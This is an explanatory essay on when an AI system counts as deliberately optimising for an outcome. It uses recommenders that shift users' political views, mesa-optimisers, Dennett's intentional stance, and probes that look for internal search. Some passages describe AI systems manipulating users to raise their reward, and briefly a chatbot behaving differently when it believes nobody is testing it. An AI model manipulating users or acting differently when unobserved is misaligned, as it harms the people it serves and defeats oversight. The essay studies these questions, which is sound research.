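# When is an AI system deliberately optimising for something? Interpretive and mechanistic criteria, and what transparency tools can settle

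## The question and the terms it needs

AI researchers and developers sometimes say that a system is "deliberately optimising for" some outcome. They mean that the system acts as it does because doing so leads to that outcome, and that the outcome is not a by-product of something else it does. Usually the outcome is one the designers never wanted, such as a chatbot winning people's approval by flattering them. Researchers disagree about what makes such a statement true. Some look for a particular kind of computation inside the system. Others think it depends on how best to explain the system's behaviour, or on how its choices would change if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did. Researchers can now read some of what happens inside a trained neural network, but whether that could settle a disputed case depends partly on what the statement means.

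Recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a person sees next, are a common example. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) pointed out that a recommender can raise its click-prediction score either by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Designers want the first and would regard the second as cheating, but the score does not distinguish between them.

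Suppose a news recommender has run for a year, and its users' political views have drifted towards positions that make their clicks easier to predict. We may not be able to tell why from the logs alone. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that when a recommender keeps learning from its own users, it is hard to tell whether the recommender has learned about them, they have changed by themselves, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

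### Three systems, one drift

At least three quite different machines could lie behind those logs.

System A contains a model of its users. Before each choice, it forecasts what the user's political views would be a month after each of several candidate sequences of articles. It gives the top score to the sequence that would leave those views most predictable and shows that sequence.

System B takes in a user's recent history and outputs an article by reflex, without forecasting or comparing anything. For example, a user who has opened two angry articles about taxes gets a third, angrier one. Nobody programmed these reflexes; they arose in training. Training produced many slightly different versions of the system and kept the ones that happened to make users' views more predictable, because those versions earned more reward.

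System C pursues clicks from users with the views they already hold. What they read still changes their views, but the change doesn't increase the system's reward. Its designers could arrange this by computing the reward as if every user still held the views they had on the first day. The change is then a side effect that plays no part in why the system acts.

B and C have rough counterparts in experiments. Krueger and his colleagues built a toy news service in which each recommender was a small network that learned only to predict the next click. They then added an outer loop of training, which ran twenty recommenders and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With the outer loop, users' interests drifted faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without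 it, but at low accuracy they caused less. None of these networks planned ahead, yet selection favoured the ones that changed their users. The researchers had programmed the simulated users to grow more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify drift but is only weak evidence of how far real readers' interests move.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran that simulation with something close to System C. In one version, they scored the recommenders as if users' preferences had stayed at their starting values. Preferences drifted more slowly but did not stop drifting, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

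Most people would say that system A deliberately optimises for changing people's views and system C does not, but system B is harder to classify.

There is a decent case for saying yes. B has its reflexes because of the drift. If the drift had not raised the reward, training would have discarded them, so a full explanation of why B shows what it shows has to mention the drift. People often talk this way about living things, as when they say that a plant grows towards the window to get more light.

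The case for saying no is that nothing in B concerns anyone's future views when it picks an article. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) take this side in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where they distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. Also using plants as their example, they write that most organisms are not trying to achieve anything and simply carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. In their terms, training optimised B to shift views, but B does not optimise for shifting them.

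Other published definitions don't settle what ordinary speech leaves unclear here. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) attributes intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition is meant to separate incidental manipulation, for instance by chance, from manipulation that belongs to a deliberate and systematic pattern aimed at a later result. B fits neither description well, because its pattern is systematic but involves no planning. Farquhar and his co-authors instead treat influence as intentional whenever a system has an incentive to influence something and does influence it, regardless of the mechanism. By that standard, B is in the same position as A.

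Talk of incentives can't replace talk of intent. An incentive is a reason to suspect a system, but it doesn't establish what the system is doing. As Carroll and colleagues use the word, an incentive exists when a behaviour would raise the reward a system receives in training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that recommenders trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. But this incentive is a fact about the training set-up, and the same set-up could produce either A or B. A system can also fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity to learn the behaviour.

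### Why designers care

The word seems to matter little for the harm already done, since the users' views moved just as far in all three cases. Carroll et al. also insist that designers stay responsible for their systems whatever anyone concludes about intent.

The three systems would respond differently if the designers noticed that angry articles cause most of the drift and pushed them down the page. We would not expect System C to make up the lost drift. System A would search for another way to cause drift at its next choice, and use it if there is one. System B would still have any other reflexes it had acquired, but it would not find new ones until someone trained it again.

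This matters most in the parts of the world that Farquhar and his co-authors call *delicate state*, which are both subtle and manipulable. A part of the world is *subtle* if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily make it go badly. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. There may be no defensible ranking of political outlooks, and it may be wrong for a designer to write one down at all. Other things are subtle for different reasons. A market price is subtle because the law may forbid anyone to reward a program for moving it. The mechanism that issues a system's own reward is subtle because a system that altered it might also escape the penalty for doing so.

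Designers cannot train a recommender to produce the right political views if nobody can write a reward for them. They can instead try to remove its incentive to change people's views in either direction. Farquhar and colleagues attempt this by rewarding only the effects of an action that do not pass through the "delicate state", which here is people's views.

That is safe only if unmotivated action is unlikely to do harm, a condition they call *stability*. Their example is a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet. If a delicate state is stable, designers can tolerate side effects on it and still have good reason to rule out motivated influence. Farquhar and his co-authors hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them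 in many directions, but they say that proving stability is an open problem. Their simulated users were not stable, and neither are the users in the running case. System C moved people as far as System A did, so removing the motive would not have protected them.

The law does not settle whether motive should count, either. Carroll and his co-authors report that market manipulation is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom has no such requirement.

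### Stances, policies and probes

Much of the argument about cases like System B goes back to a distinction from the philosophy of mind. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. Taking the *physical stance* means working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this would predict every move, but in practice people use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. Taking the *design stance* means following the program's instructions and assuming that the machine works as designed. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and asking which move would be most rational given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information it has. Dennett thought the choice among the stances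 was pragmatic. A repairman takes the physical stance, someone redesigning the program takes the design stance, and an opponent who wants to avoid losing takes the intentional stance. He noted that even then, the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

The intentional stance is perhaps too easy to adopt. One can say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses this example and sets out a condition that helps to show when such a description adds something, which is that it groups behaviours that no single mechanism explains as a group. "It wants food" meets this condition when said of an animal, because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, and no single chemical or physiological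 explanation covers just those behaviours. The thermostat does not meet it, because one simple mechanism already covers everything it does.

For System B, this suggests that the answer may depend on how varied its reflexes are. If B has a single reflex about angry tax articles, describing that reflex is enough. If it has ten thousand reflexes, across every topic and format, that all push readers towards predictability, "it is after predictable users" seems to be the only short description that fits. The description is then harder to dismiss as a figure of speech, though this doesn't prove that it is true in whatever sense worried the designers.

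A *policy* is the rule that specifies what a system would do for every possible input, including inputs it will never meet. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive material to users who each like either comedy or drama. Two policies tie for the most watch-time. One matches each user's taste, and the other shows everybody the addictive material. So we cannot tell which policy a system has just from knowing what it is rewarded for.

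An *objective* is the quantity by which a system scores its options. It is *represented* when an internal state encodes it and the system uses that state in the scoring. *Internal search* is a computation that evaluates several candidate actions or plans and selects among them by score. System A has internal search and a represented objective that concerns users' views, while System B has neither search nor a represented objective. System C could well run a search, but its score would concern clicks.

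A *transparency tool* is any method that draws evidence from a system's internal states and not only from its outputs. Two kinds matter most here. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its parts as it works. Carroll and his co-authors mention similar studies. One found activation patterns that tracked the status of the flag in agents trained to play capture-the-flag. Another found evidence that language models trained only on transcripts of a board game had learned to model the state of the board. A probe on System A might likewise find a forecast of the user's views. But networks can carry information that they never use, and System C might track people's politics without its choices depending on the result. An *activation intervention* tests whether a network uses the information.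 The researcher changes the internal state, say by overwriting the forecast, and observes whether the recommendation changes too.

### What the claim means, and what would support it

The question of what "System B optimises for changing views" means is separate from the question of what would count as evidence for it. People often confuse the two, and assume that anyone who defines optimisation by behaviour must have no use for a probe.

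That does not follow. To call a pane of glass brittle is to say, roughly, that it would break if knocked, but an engineer can find out that it is brittle by examining its structure. Similarly, someone who defines optimisation entirely by behaviour can still look for evidence of it inside a neural network. The definition covers the whole policy, but testers see only a small part of it, and the internal states may be the best guide to the rest. Likewise, someone who defines optimisation by internal search may learn about it from behaviour. If a recommender meets a kind of user that never appeared in its training and steers that user's views efficiently from the first day, it becomes more plausible that the system contains an internal forecast. Dennett would have discouraged this inference. He argued that a prediction from the intentional stance does not assume any particular design, so its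 success cannot confirm or disconfirm a claim about the system's design. How far that holds for trained networks is partly an empirical matter.

Keeping the two questions apart also shows which difficulties better tools could remove. Carroll and his co-authors report that there is no consensus on how to measure intent, partly because researchers haven't agreed on what it means to understand a system as planning towards an objective. Better tools won't settle that disagreement. They might help a good deal with another difficulty the paper describes: several proposed criteria refer to a system's utility function and its model of the world, which in language models are implicit and hard to access. Ward and his co-authors try to connect the two questions. They define intent once in terms of the agent's own model of the world and once in terms of behaviour alone, and they prove that the definitions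 agree for an agent that is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Real systems may well not meet those conditions, in which case the choice of definition still matters.

There are three competing views of what it means for a system to deliberately optimise for X. On the *mechanistic view*, a system optimises for X only if it internally generates options and scores them by a represented objective that concerns X. On the *interpretive view*, a system optimises for X when describing it that way best explains and predicts its behaviour. On the *counterfactual view*, a system intends X if it would no longer need its chosen action if X were guaranteed under another action. Ward and colleagues give the example of a gardener who waters her plants to make them grow, and who would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

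## The view that optimising means running an internal search

Hubinger and colleagues gave the mechanistic view its standard definition in 2019. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function that is explicitly represented within the system.

### The definition, part by part

The *search space* is the set of options the system chooses among, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies. For System A, the recommender that forecasts its users' views, it is the set of candidate article sequences. The *search* is the process of going through that space and evaluating its members. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, counts as a search because it moves through possible settings of a network's weights and keeps improving them. A planning program counts because it goes through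 plans. The *objective* has to be represented inside the system, so it isn't enough that an observer could write down a function that the system's choices happen to maximise.

The paper's example of something that fails the test is a bottle cap. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not optimising for that, because it runs no algorithm. The optimiser is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible ways to close a bottle. System B, which picks articles by reflex, seems to be like the cap, since the only search in its history was its training.

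Hubinger and his co-authors call the training process the *base optimiser* and its criterion the *base objective*. If training produces a network that itself runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimiser* (they use *mesa*, from Greek, as the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion it searches by is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training. The term *mesa-optimiser* refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

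The mesa-objective is easily confused with what the paper calls the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its actions. More exactly, it is what we would recover with perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a system's actions to a reward function that would make those actions the best ones. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick or a bottle cap, because we can always define a useless one that awards one point for doing exactly what the thing does and zero for anything else.

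But a system with no mesa-objective can still have a quite informative behavioural objective. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that they relied mostly on a collection of heuristics and did little search, yet anyone watching could see that they played to win. Systems A and B could likewise share a behavioural objective. Both would appear to aim for predictable users, though only A would have a mesa-objective.

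### Why define it by mechanism

Hubinger complained in the interview that behavioural definitions, such as one based on Dennett's intentional stance, make it hard to say when training will produce an optimiser. He did not claim that these definitions are wrong.

Training rewards a network for its outputs and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, does not directly select any particular mesa-objective. Many different networks can do equally well on the same training data. Which one we get depends on the *inductive biases* of the training process, its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others, such as simple ones over complicated ones. These biases act on a network's internals, so to know whether they favour optimisers, we need to know what an optimiser looks like inside and how simple it is.

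Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested that behaviour might instead be easier to make predictions about, because gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and researchers knew very little about the insides of networks. Hubinger replied with an example. Suppose we train a network on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and reward it for reaching the exit. We then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may get lost, solve the maze and reach the exit, or navigate just as skilfully to the arrow. A network that goes to the exit and one that goes to the arrow could have behaved identically in training, so we could not have told from that behaviour which one we had.

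This example supports slightly less than Hubinger wants it to. It shows that behaviour in training doesn't determine a network's objective, but not that a network needs an internal search to head for the arrow, since a set of reflexes might do that too. The 2019 paper acknowledges this gap in a footnote, which says that the paper assumes search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

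The definition is more useful when they ask which tasks favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit cuts the set of possible policies in half. Suppose that training has *P* bits to spend and that the world contains *N* kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning reflexes, but it then has to divide them among all *N* situations. Or it can spend *f(x)* bits on building a search, which contributes *x* bits in whichever situation the system meets. Each situation then gets a total of

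(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the value of *x* that makes this total as large as possible.

Search helps more when the world is more varied, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and building a search of *x* bits uses *x*² bits. With only 2 kinds of user, tuning alone gives each kind 5,000 bits, and adding the best possible search raises that by half a bit. With 100 kinds of user, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits. Building a 50-bit search uses 2,500 bits and leaves 75 bits of tuning for each kind, for a total of 125 bits each.

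Hubinger and his co-authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For example, real users aren't completely different from one another, so a reflex that works on one angry user will probably work on plenty of others. But other considerations support the same conclusion. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes. A training process that is biased towards short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

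A need for speed works against internal search, because comparing options takes time. "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that penalising a network for slow computation would make mesa-optimisers less likely. A news recommender has varied readers, which favours something like A, but it also has to fill a page in a fraction of a second for millions of people, which favours something like B. It is hard to say in advance which pressure would be stronger.

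### Steering without searching

Abram Demski questioned where the paper drew the boundary of optimisation. In *Selection vs Control*, he divides optimisation into two clusters. A *selection* process can try any option in its search space and gets direct feedback on how good each one is, and only its final output matters. A *control* process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course as it flies, and every adjustment matters because it can't try ten paths and keep the best.

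The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski thinks this excludes some fairly powerful systems. A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it is off, and one can imagine a similar system with so many sensors and corrections that no single part represents the target. Plants are like very complex thermostats. A guided missile may even have a simple model of the world and represent its objective within that model, but if it steers by a formula and never searches, it has no mesa-objective. A chess program is a controller because every move in the game matters, but it also uses selection internally, examining many moves before it makes one. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like before they reach the stage of searching internally.

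System A is built like the chess program. System B is harder to classify, but it now seems unfair to compare it to a bottle cap, which has no real sensors or moving parts. B has a kind of sensor in the reader's recent history and can act by choosing the next article. If a reader starts to drift back towards less predictable views, the history changes, and the article B shows may change too. With enough reflexes, B forms a feedback loop that keeps readers' views predictable, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 65 degrees, but if it has only a few, the loop breaks as soon as a reader does something unusual.

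A co-author of the 2019 paper replied to Demski in the comments and endorsed the distinction. The co-author said the paper concentrated on selection because of a hunch that, given a very different input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument, and added that a distinction based purely on behaviour would be good to have, since behaviour is what causes harm, but the team had not been able to come up with one.

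Another commenter objected to treating search as the more advanced of the two. If a hot tub is too cold, you turn the heater on without searching through possible heating schedules, because control theory already gives the answer. On this account, we resort to searching when we don't know how our actions lead to results. Demski replied that search also needs a good model of the situation, and works best in a game like chess, where the rules are perfectly known. But the commenter has a point, since a recommender might contain no search because a simple formula turned out to be enough to make its users predictable.

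The definition can also include systems that don't steer anything, as Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, points out in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. A program that solves linear programming problems runs an optimisation algorithm, but there is no reason to think that its output pushes the world in any direction. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up its next action in a table does push its environment in a direction, though it runs no internal optimisation algorithm. A recommender that ran an elaborate search to fit headlines into a page layout would be an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but that wouldn't show whether it was optimising for changes in anyone's politics. To show that it was, one would have to find a search whose objective concerns people's views.

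### Doing the work in advance

Beren Millidge draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, based on when the optimising happens. A *direct* optimiser works out its answer afresh for each case. If *S(u, a)* is the score for showing article sequence *a* to user *u*, a direct optimiser computes *S* for many sequences for that user and picks the one with the highest score. An *amortised* optimiser instead learns a function from users to sequences. Training adjusts that function until it gives good answers across a large set of past cases, and each new user then needs only one quick pass through it. It is called amortised because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many later uses, each of which needs little.

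System A is a direct optimiser and System B is an amortised one. According to Millidge, they should behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Given enough computing time, a direct optimiser can behave quite unlike it has before. An amortised optimiser's behaviour depends on how its learned function generalises, and Millidge expects it to stay close to what worked in the past. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortised one must be trained on millions of games.

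Suppose the news site opens in a country whose politics are new to both recommenders. If System A has a good model of how people respond to what they read, it can plan for the new readers from the start. System B would treat each new reader like the old readers with the most similar histories, and might well push their views in no particular direction. But as Demski notes, a search can only do as well as its model. If A's model of the new readers is badly wrong, A will choose as badly as B, even though it searches just as hard as before.

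Engineers often combine search with learned functions. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, used learned functions to suggest promising moves and estimate how good positions were, and these guided its search. Millidge reads cognitive science research as showing that people combine the two as well, responding more or less automatically when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when the task is new and they have the energy.

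In Millidge's terms, the worry about mesa-optimisers is that amortised training will produce a direct optimiser inside the learned function. Millidge tentatively thought that the networks of the time were poorly suited to this, because they computed each output in a fixed number of steps and could not loop. But a language model can carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes, so a search could form across many outputs even if no single output involved enough computation for one.

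*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that we shouldn't expect the optimiser to be a separate part of a network. A network whose layers each run once would be inefficient at repeating one simple step, which is the kind of procedure people often look for, because it would need another copy of the machinery in each layer. The paper compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster uses heuristics and probably doesn't work through lines of play in that second, but years of working through them shaped the heuristics, which approximate what that search would find.

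If this is right, optimisation inside networks is a matter of degree. The authors expected each generation of language models to do a little more of it than the last, with no clear threshold where it begins. They also made testable predictions. They predicted that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, would use heuristics with some aspects of the textbook algorithms rather than rediscover the algorithms themselves. They also predicted that a language model would use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one search procedure could in theory serve for both. They had become more pessimistic about finding general tools for detecting whether a model was optimising.

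Many real recommenders might then fall between A and B. One might use reflexes to discard all but three sequences, make a crude forecast for each, and usually but not always pick the sequence with the highest forecast. That system runs a search with an objective, but its reflexes mostly determine the outcome before the search begins.

### Goals that can't be separated out

The objective can be as messy as the search. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith says he thinks people discussing AI often assume that a system divides into a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which contains its knowledge and its ability to reason about means. In a *clean* system, one could change the goal in the slot and the same engine would pursue the new one. In a *messy* system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular situations,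 and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

As described, System A is clean, in that its score is separate from its forecasts. If we replaced the score with one favouring the sequences that would change a user's views least, the same forecasts would serve to keep those views steady. System B has no separate score to replace, so someone would have to alter its reflexes one by one or retrain it. This difference also affects what training can do by accident. Carlsmith suggests that if goals and abilities are mixed together, we shouldn't imagine training redirecting a capable system towards a new goal with one tiny adjustment.

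Carlsmith guesses that people are somewhere in the middle. Given an unfamiliar task, they will often reason their way to a decent first attempt. But they may also not want a cookie until they pass the jar, and then reach in without thinking. Our abilities also don't serve all our goals equally well. Carlsmith imagines two equally fit and intelligent men who work on a factory farm. One loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while the other enjoys doing the work efficiently. The animal lover will probably be worse at it, however hard he tries, because his compassion gets in the way.

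### Is the definition too narrow?

The main objection to the 2019 definition is that it leaves out too much of what originally worried people. A version of System B with reflexes for every kind of reader, topic and format would do much of what A does, and the fact that it never compared options internally would hardly reassure its users. An extreme case is a lookup table that lists A's choice for every possible input, much like a machine the philosopher Ned Block described. The table would behave exactly as A does but would not count as an optimiser under the definition.

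Filan put a version of this to Hubinger on AXRP, and Hubinger answered that training would be very unlikely to produce such a table. In a varied world, the table would have to store the results of a complex optimisation for a huge number of situations, including some that never arose in training, whereas neural networks learn simple functions that generalise. This is a good answer about lookup tables but a weaker one about B, which could be far smaller than a table and still cover many situations. Demski adds that a missile-like controller, with a model of the world and an objective but no search, might also be fairly simple. If designers limited computation to prevent mesa-optimisers, such a controller could stay within the limit because it needs little computation. Hubinger conceded in the interview that the definition does not necessarily cover every kind of model that he and his co-authors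 were concerned about.

It is less clear that humans meet the definition, although they were meant to illustrate it, with evolution as the base optimiser and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser it produced. We often act out of habit or impulse. Even when we deliberate, we usually consider a few options that came to mind without any search that we know of, and it is doubtful that any part of the brain stores an objective function that one could read off. If people don't meet the definition, we can hardly rely on it to identify what makes a system dangerous.

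Filan asked whether he was a mesa-optimiser, and if so, what his mesa-objective was, given that he jumps at loud noises, cooks when he is hungry, and was conducting the interview because it was in the calendar. Hubinger said it would be hopelessly inefficient to run a big search before moving each muscle, but people clearly search and plan some of the time, for example when they choose a long-term strategy. They may also use search to revise the heuristics they rely on the rest of the time. He counted humans as mesa-optimisers, though not central examples, and he didn't claim to know what their mesa-objective is.

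A sensible reply is that a system can be optimising for X without doing so all the time. Suppose that a recommender chooses by reflex ninety-nine times out of a hundred. The other time, it forecasts the user's views and picks the sequence that would make them most predictable. It makes almost all its choices the way System B does, but it could still find a way round its designers' fixes without retraining, which System A could do faster and System B couldn't do at all. So we should ask whether a search for X explains some real part of what the system does, rather than everything it does.

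This reply works fairly well for people, provided we are relaxed about what counts as a represented objective. It does not help with B, which never searches, so anyone who holds the mechanistic view has to accept that B is not optimising for changes in people's views, however much harm it does. That seems tolerable as an account of "deliberately", since plenty of harm is not deliberate. But the definition becomes a problem if designers assume it covers every system they need to fear, and approve a system because they found no search in it.

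### What a tool would have to find

On the mechanistic view, the dispute about the news recommender depends on whether the system runs an internal search. This assumes that "runs a search" refers to something definite in a network, which some people doubt. Behaviour can make one answer more likely but can't establish it, because a search and a sufficiently large set of reflexes can give the same outputs throughout testing and, in principle, on every possible input.

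Transparency tools are therefore indispensable on this view, but their task is difficult. When Filan asked Hubinger in 2021 how many trained networks were mesa-optimisers, Hubinger said he had no idea. He guessed that most were not, but nobody could see inside them well enough to check. Hubinger and colleagues had also noted in 2019 that there was no general and precise definition of "optimiser" to check a network against. Researchers have since found networks that plan ahead, so the difficulty of seeing inside networks is less severe than it was, but better tools don't by themselves provide a more precise definition.

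Filan also came up with a small program that shows how a transparency tool could mislead. It has a variable called "my_utility", which is the length of a path through a maze, and a function called "my_maximizer". The function is badly programmed and minimises whatever it receives. Anyone who could read the names but not the code would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, when it looks for the shortest. Hubinger agreed that the real objective is the negative of the one the names suggest, and took the example to show that a tool has to reveal how a model works, not just how its parts are labelled.

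The same mistake would be easy to make with System A. Suppose a probe finds that A forecasts how predictable the user will become after each candidate sequence. This wouldn't by itself show that A is optimising for predictability, because a recommender designed to protect people's views might contain exactly the same forecast and use it to reject the worst sequences. An activation intervention that raised the forecast for one sequence could distinguish the two systems, since A would become more likely to show that sequence and the protective system would become less likely to.

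## The view that optimising is an interpretation of behaviour

If we looked inside System B with a transparency tool, we would find no search and no score for users' views. On the mechanistic view, that is enough to conclude that B is not optimising for changes in anyone's politics. On the interpretive view, we would still have to ask how well we can predict B by supposing that it wants predictable users, and whether some other description predicts it better.

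### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett first offered the intentional stance as a way to predict a chess computer. He later made it the test of whether a system has beliefs and goals. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's 2009 statement that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance is, by definition, an intentional system".

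When we take the intentional stance, we credit a system with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. We might suppose that System B wants its readers to be predictable and believes, from a reader's last ten clicks, that the reader is wavering about taxes. We would then predict an article that pushes the reader firmly to one side. If such predictions keep coming true across many readers and topics, B has the goal of making readers predictable, in the only sense of having a goal that Dennett recognises.

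*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that goals are more than a convenient fiction for people who can't do the physics. It imagines Martians who can predict every movement a stockbroker makes as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, down to the vibrations of his vocal cords, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. But he could have moved his fingers differently, or someone else could have placed the order, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Martians who failed to notice this would have missed something real, even though all their predictions were right. By the same argument, talking about B's goals could pick out something real even if a good enough physicist could in principle predict everything B does from the currents in its chips.

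Dennett then has a Martian compete with a human being. Both watch a woman on the phone ask her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and can't see how the human managed without one. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett writes that the human's success would look "marvelous and inexplicable" to anyone who lacked the intentional stance. He says the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires persist through physical disturbances that might as well be random. For example, if the husband's usual road is closed, he will take another, and the car will still arrive.

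Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued more generally that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Suppose someone has flipped some of the dots at random in a picture of black and white stripes. If only one dot in a hundred is wrong, saying "stripes" and listing the exceptions is much quicker than listing the colour of every dot. If half the dots are wrong, the stripes have gone. Similarly, "It wants predictable users" might replace a very long list of what B shows to whom, with a few errors.

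Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is an abstract point, so we can't find it by taking the chair apart, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. He contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He considered centres of gravity real because they are good abstract objects, and he wanted beliefs and desires to be real in the same way.

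Dennett put this less firmly in 1987. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his sketch of an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although we can hardly do without talking about them. In a chapter on Dennett's later article "Real Patterns", Wallace reads it as a way out of a dilemma in which beliefs either are particular bits of brain or don't exist and have no place in a science of the mind. Dennett rejects both options, because a belief can be a real pattern in a system's behavioural dispositions.

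On this reading, statements about goals can be plainly true or false. System C's readers' views drift, but anyone who assumed that its goal was to cause drift would often predict its behaviour wrongly, because C picks the article most likely to get a click even when that article doesn't change people's views. A "goal" that lists everything a system does doesn't help us predict its behaviour either, because we would need to know the behaviour before we could state the goal.

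### The chess program and its queen

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing stored in the rival program meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from the way its parts worked together.

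The rival program contained many explicit representations, and someone could have read them all correctly and still missed the habit its opponents most needed to know about. So if we search a chatbot's network for a stored instruction to flatter the user and find nothing, we have learned fairly little about whether the chatbot is optimising for the user's approval.

A mechanist can reasonably reply that if the program searches for positions with a high score, and its scoring rule overrates active pieces, then it is optimising for that score and the early queen moves are a by-product. In a position where moving the queen early would lower the score, the program wouldn't do it. So "it overrates active pieces" is a better description than "it wants its queen out", even if we care only about prediction.

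Dennett can accept all of that, since his test is which description predicts best, but he would add that the better description need not appear anywhere in the program either. His example shows that an attribution can be useful and accurate without matching any stored statement. It doesn't show that the program had no explicit objective, or that every predictable habit is a goal.

### Behaviour in every possible situation

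AI alignment researchers have taken up the interpretive view. One of them argued that people ask whether a system is goal-directed because they want to know whether goal-directed systems are dangerous, and whether systems without goals could compete with them. Both depend on what a system does. Two systems that always do the same thing are equally dangerous and equally useful, so the researcher concluded that we should call both of them goal-directed or neither, even if one contained a giant lookup table and the other a little person making the decisions.

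One critic replied that this doesn't follow, because goals cause behaviour and not the other way round. For comparison, two houses might burn in the same way, one because of arson and the other because of a faulty wire. The damage depends only on the fire, but we don't define arson by the damage. The researcher conceded most of this criticism but still disagreed with the conclusion.

Another critic compared goals to anger. Angry people are more likely to punch you, but there is more to anger than a tendency to punch. Anger also makes people fantasise about punching, and people can pretend to be angry when they aren't. The critic therefore expected any behavioural definition of anger or of goals to miss much of what matters about them.

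The researcher answered that if we want to know about someone's anger only to predict whether they will punch us, we should define it by behaviour. If someone pretending to be angry acts exactly like someone who is angry, the difference doesn't matter for that prediction. This is more plausible than it sounds, because by "behaviour" the researcher meant what the person would do in all situations at all times, not just what we might see in an afternoon. Nobody could observe all of that or even write it down. In this report's terms, it is the person's whole policy. Someone pretending to be angry will usually stop when nobody is watching or when the pretence becomes too hard to keep up, and the policy includes those situations. A chatbot's policy likewise includes what it would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

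The researcher also agreed that in practice we have to look inside a system to learn about its goals, but counted what we find there as evidence, not as part of the definition.

The critic doubted that the extreme case should influence our concepts. They argued that two generally intelligent systems could hardly behave identically in every situation without thinking in basically the same way, unless one was an infinite lookup table. Similarly, someone building a rocket needs to know which parts are longer than others, and it doesn't help to point out that lengths change near the speed of light. This seems right, but it supports both sides, because if identical behaviour nearly always comes from similar thinking, the behavioural and structural definitions will rarely classify a real system differently.

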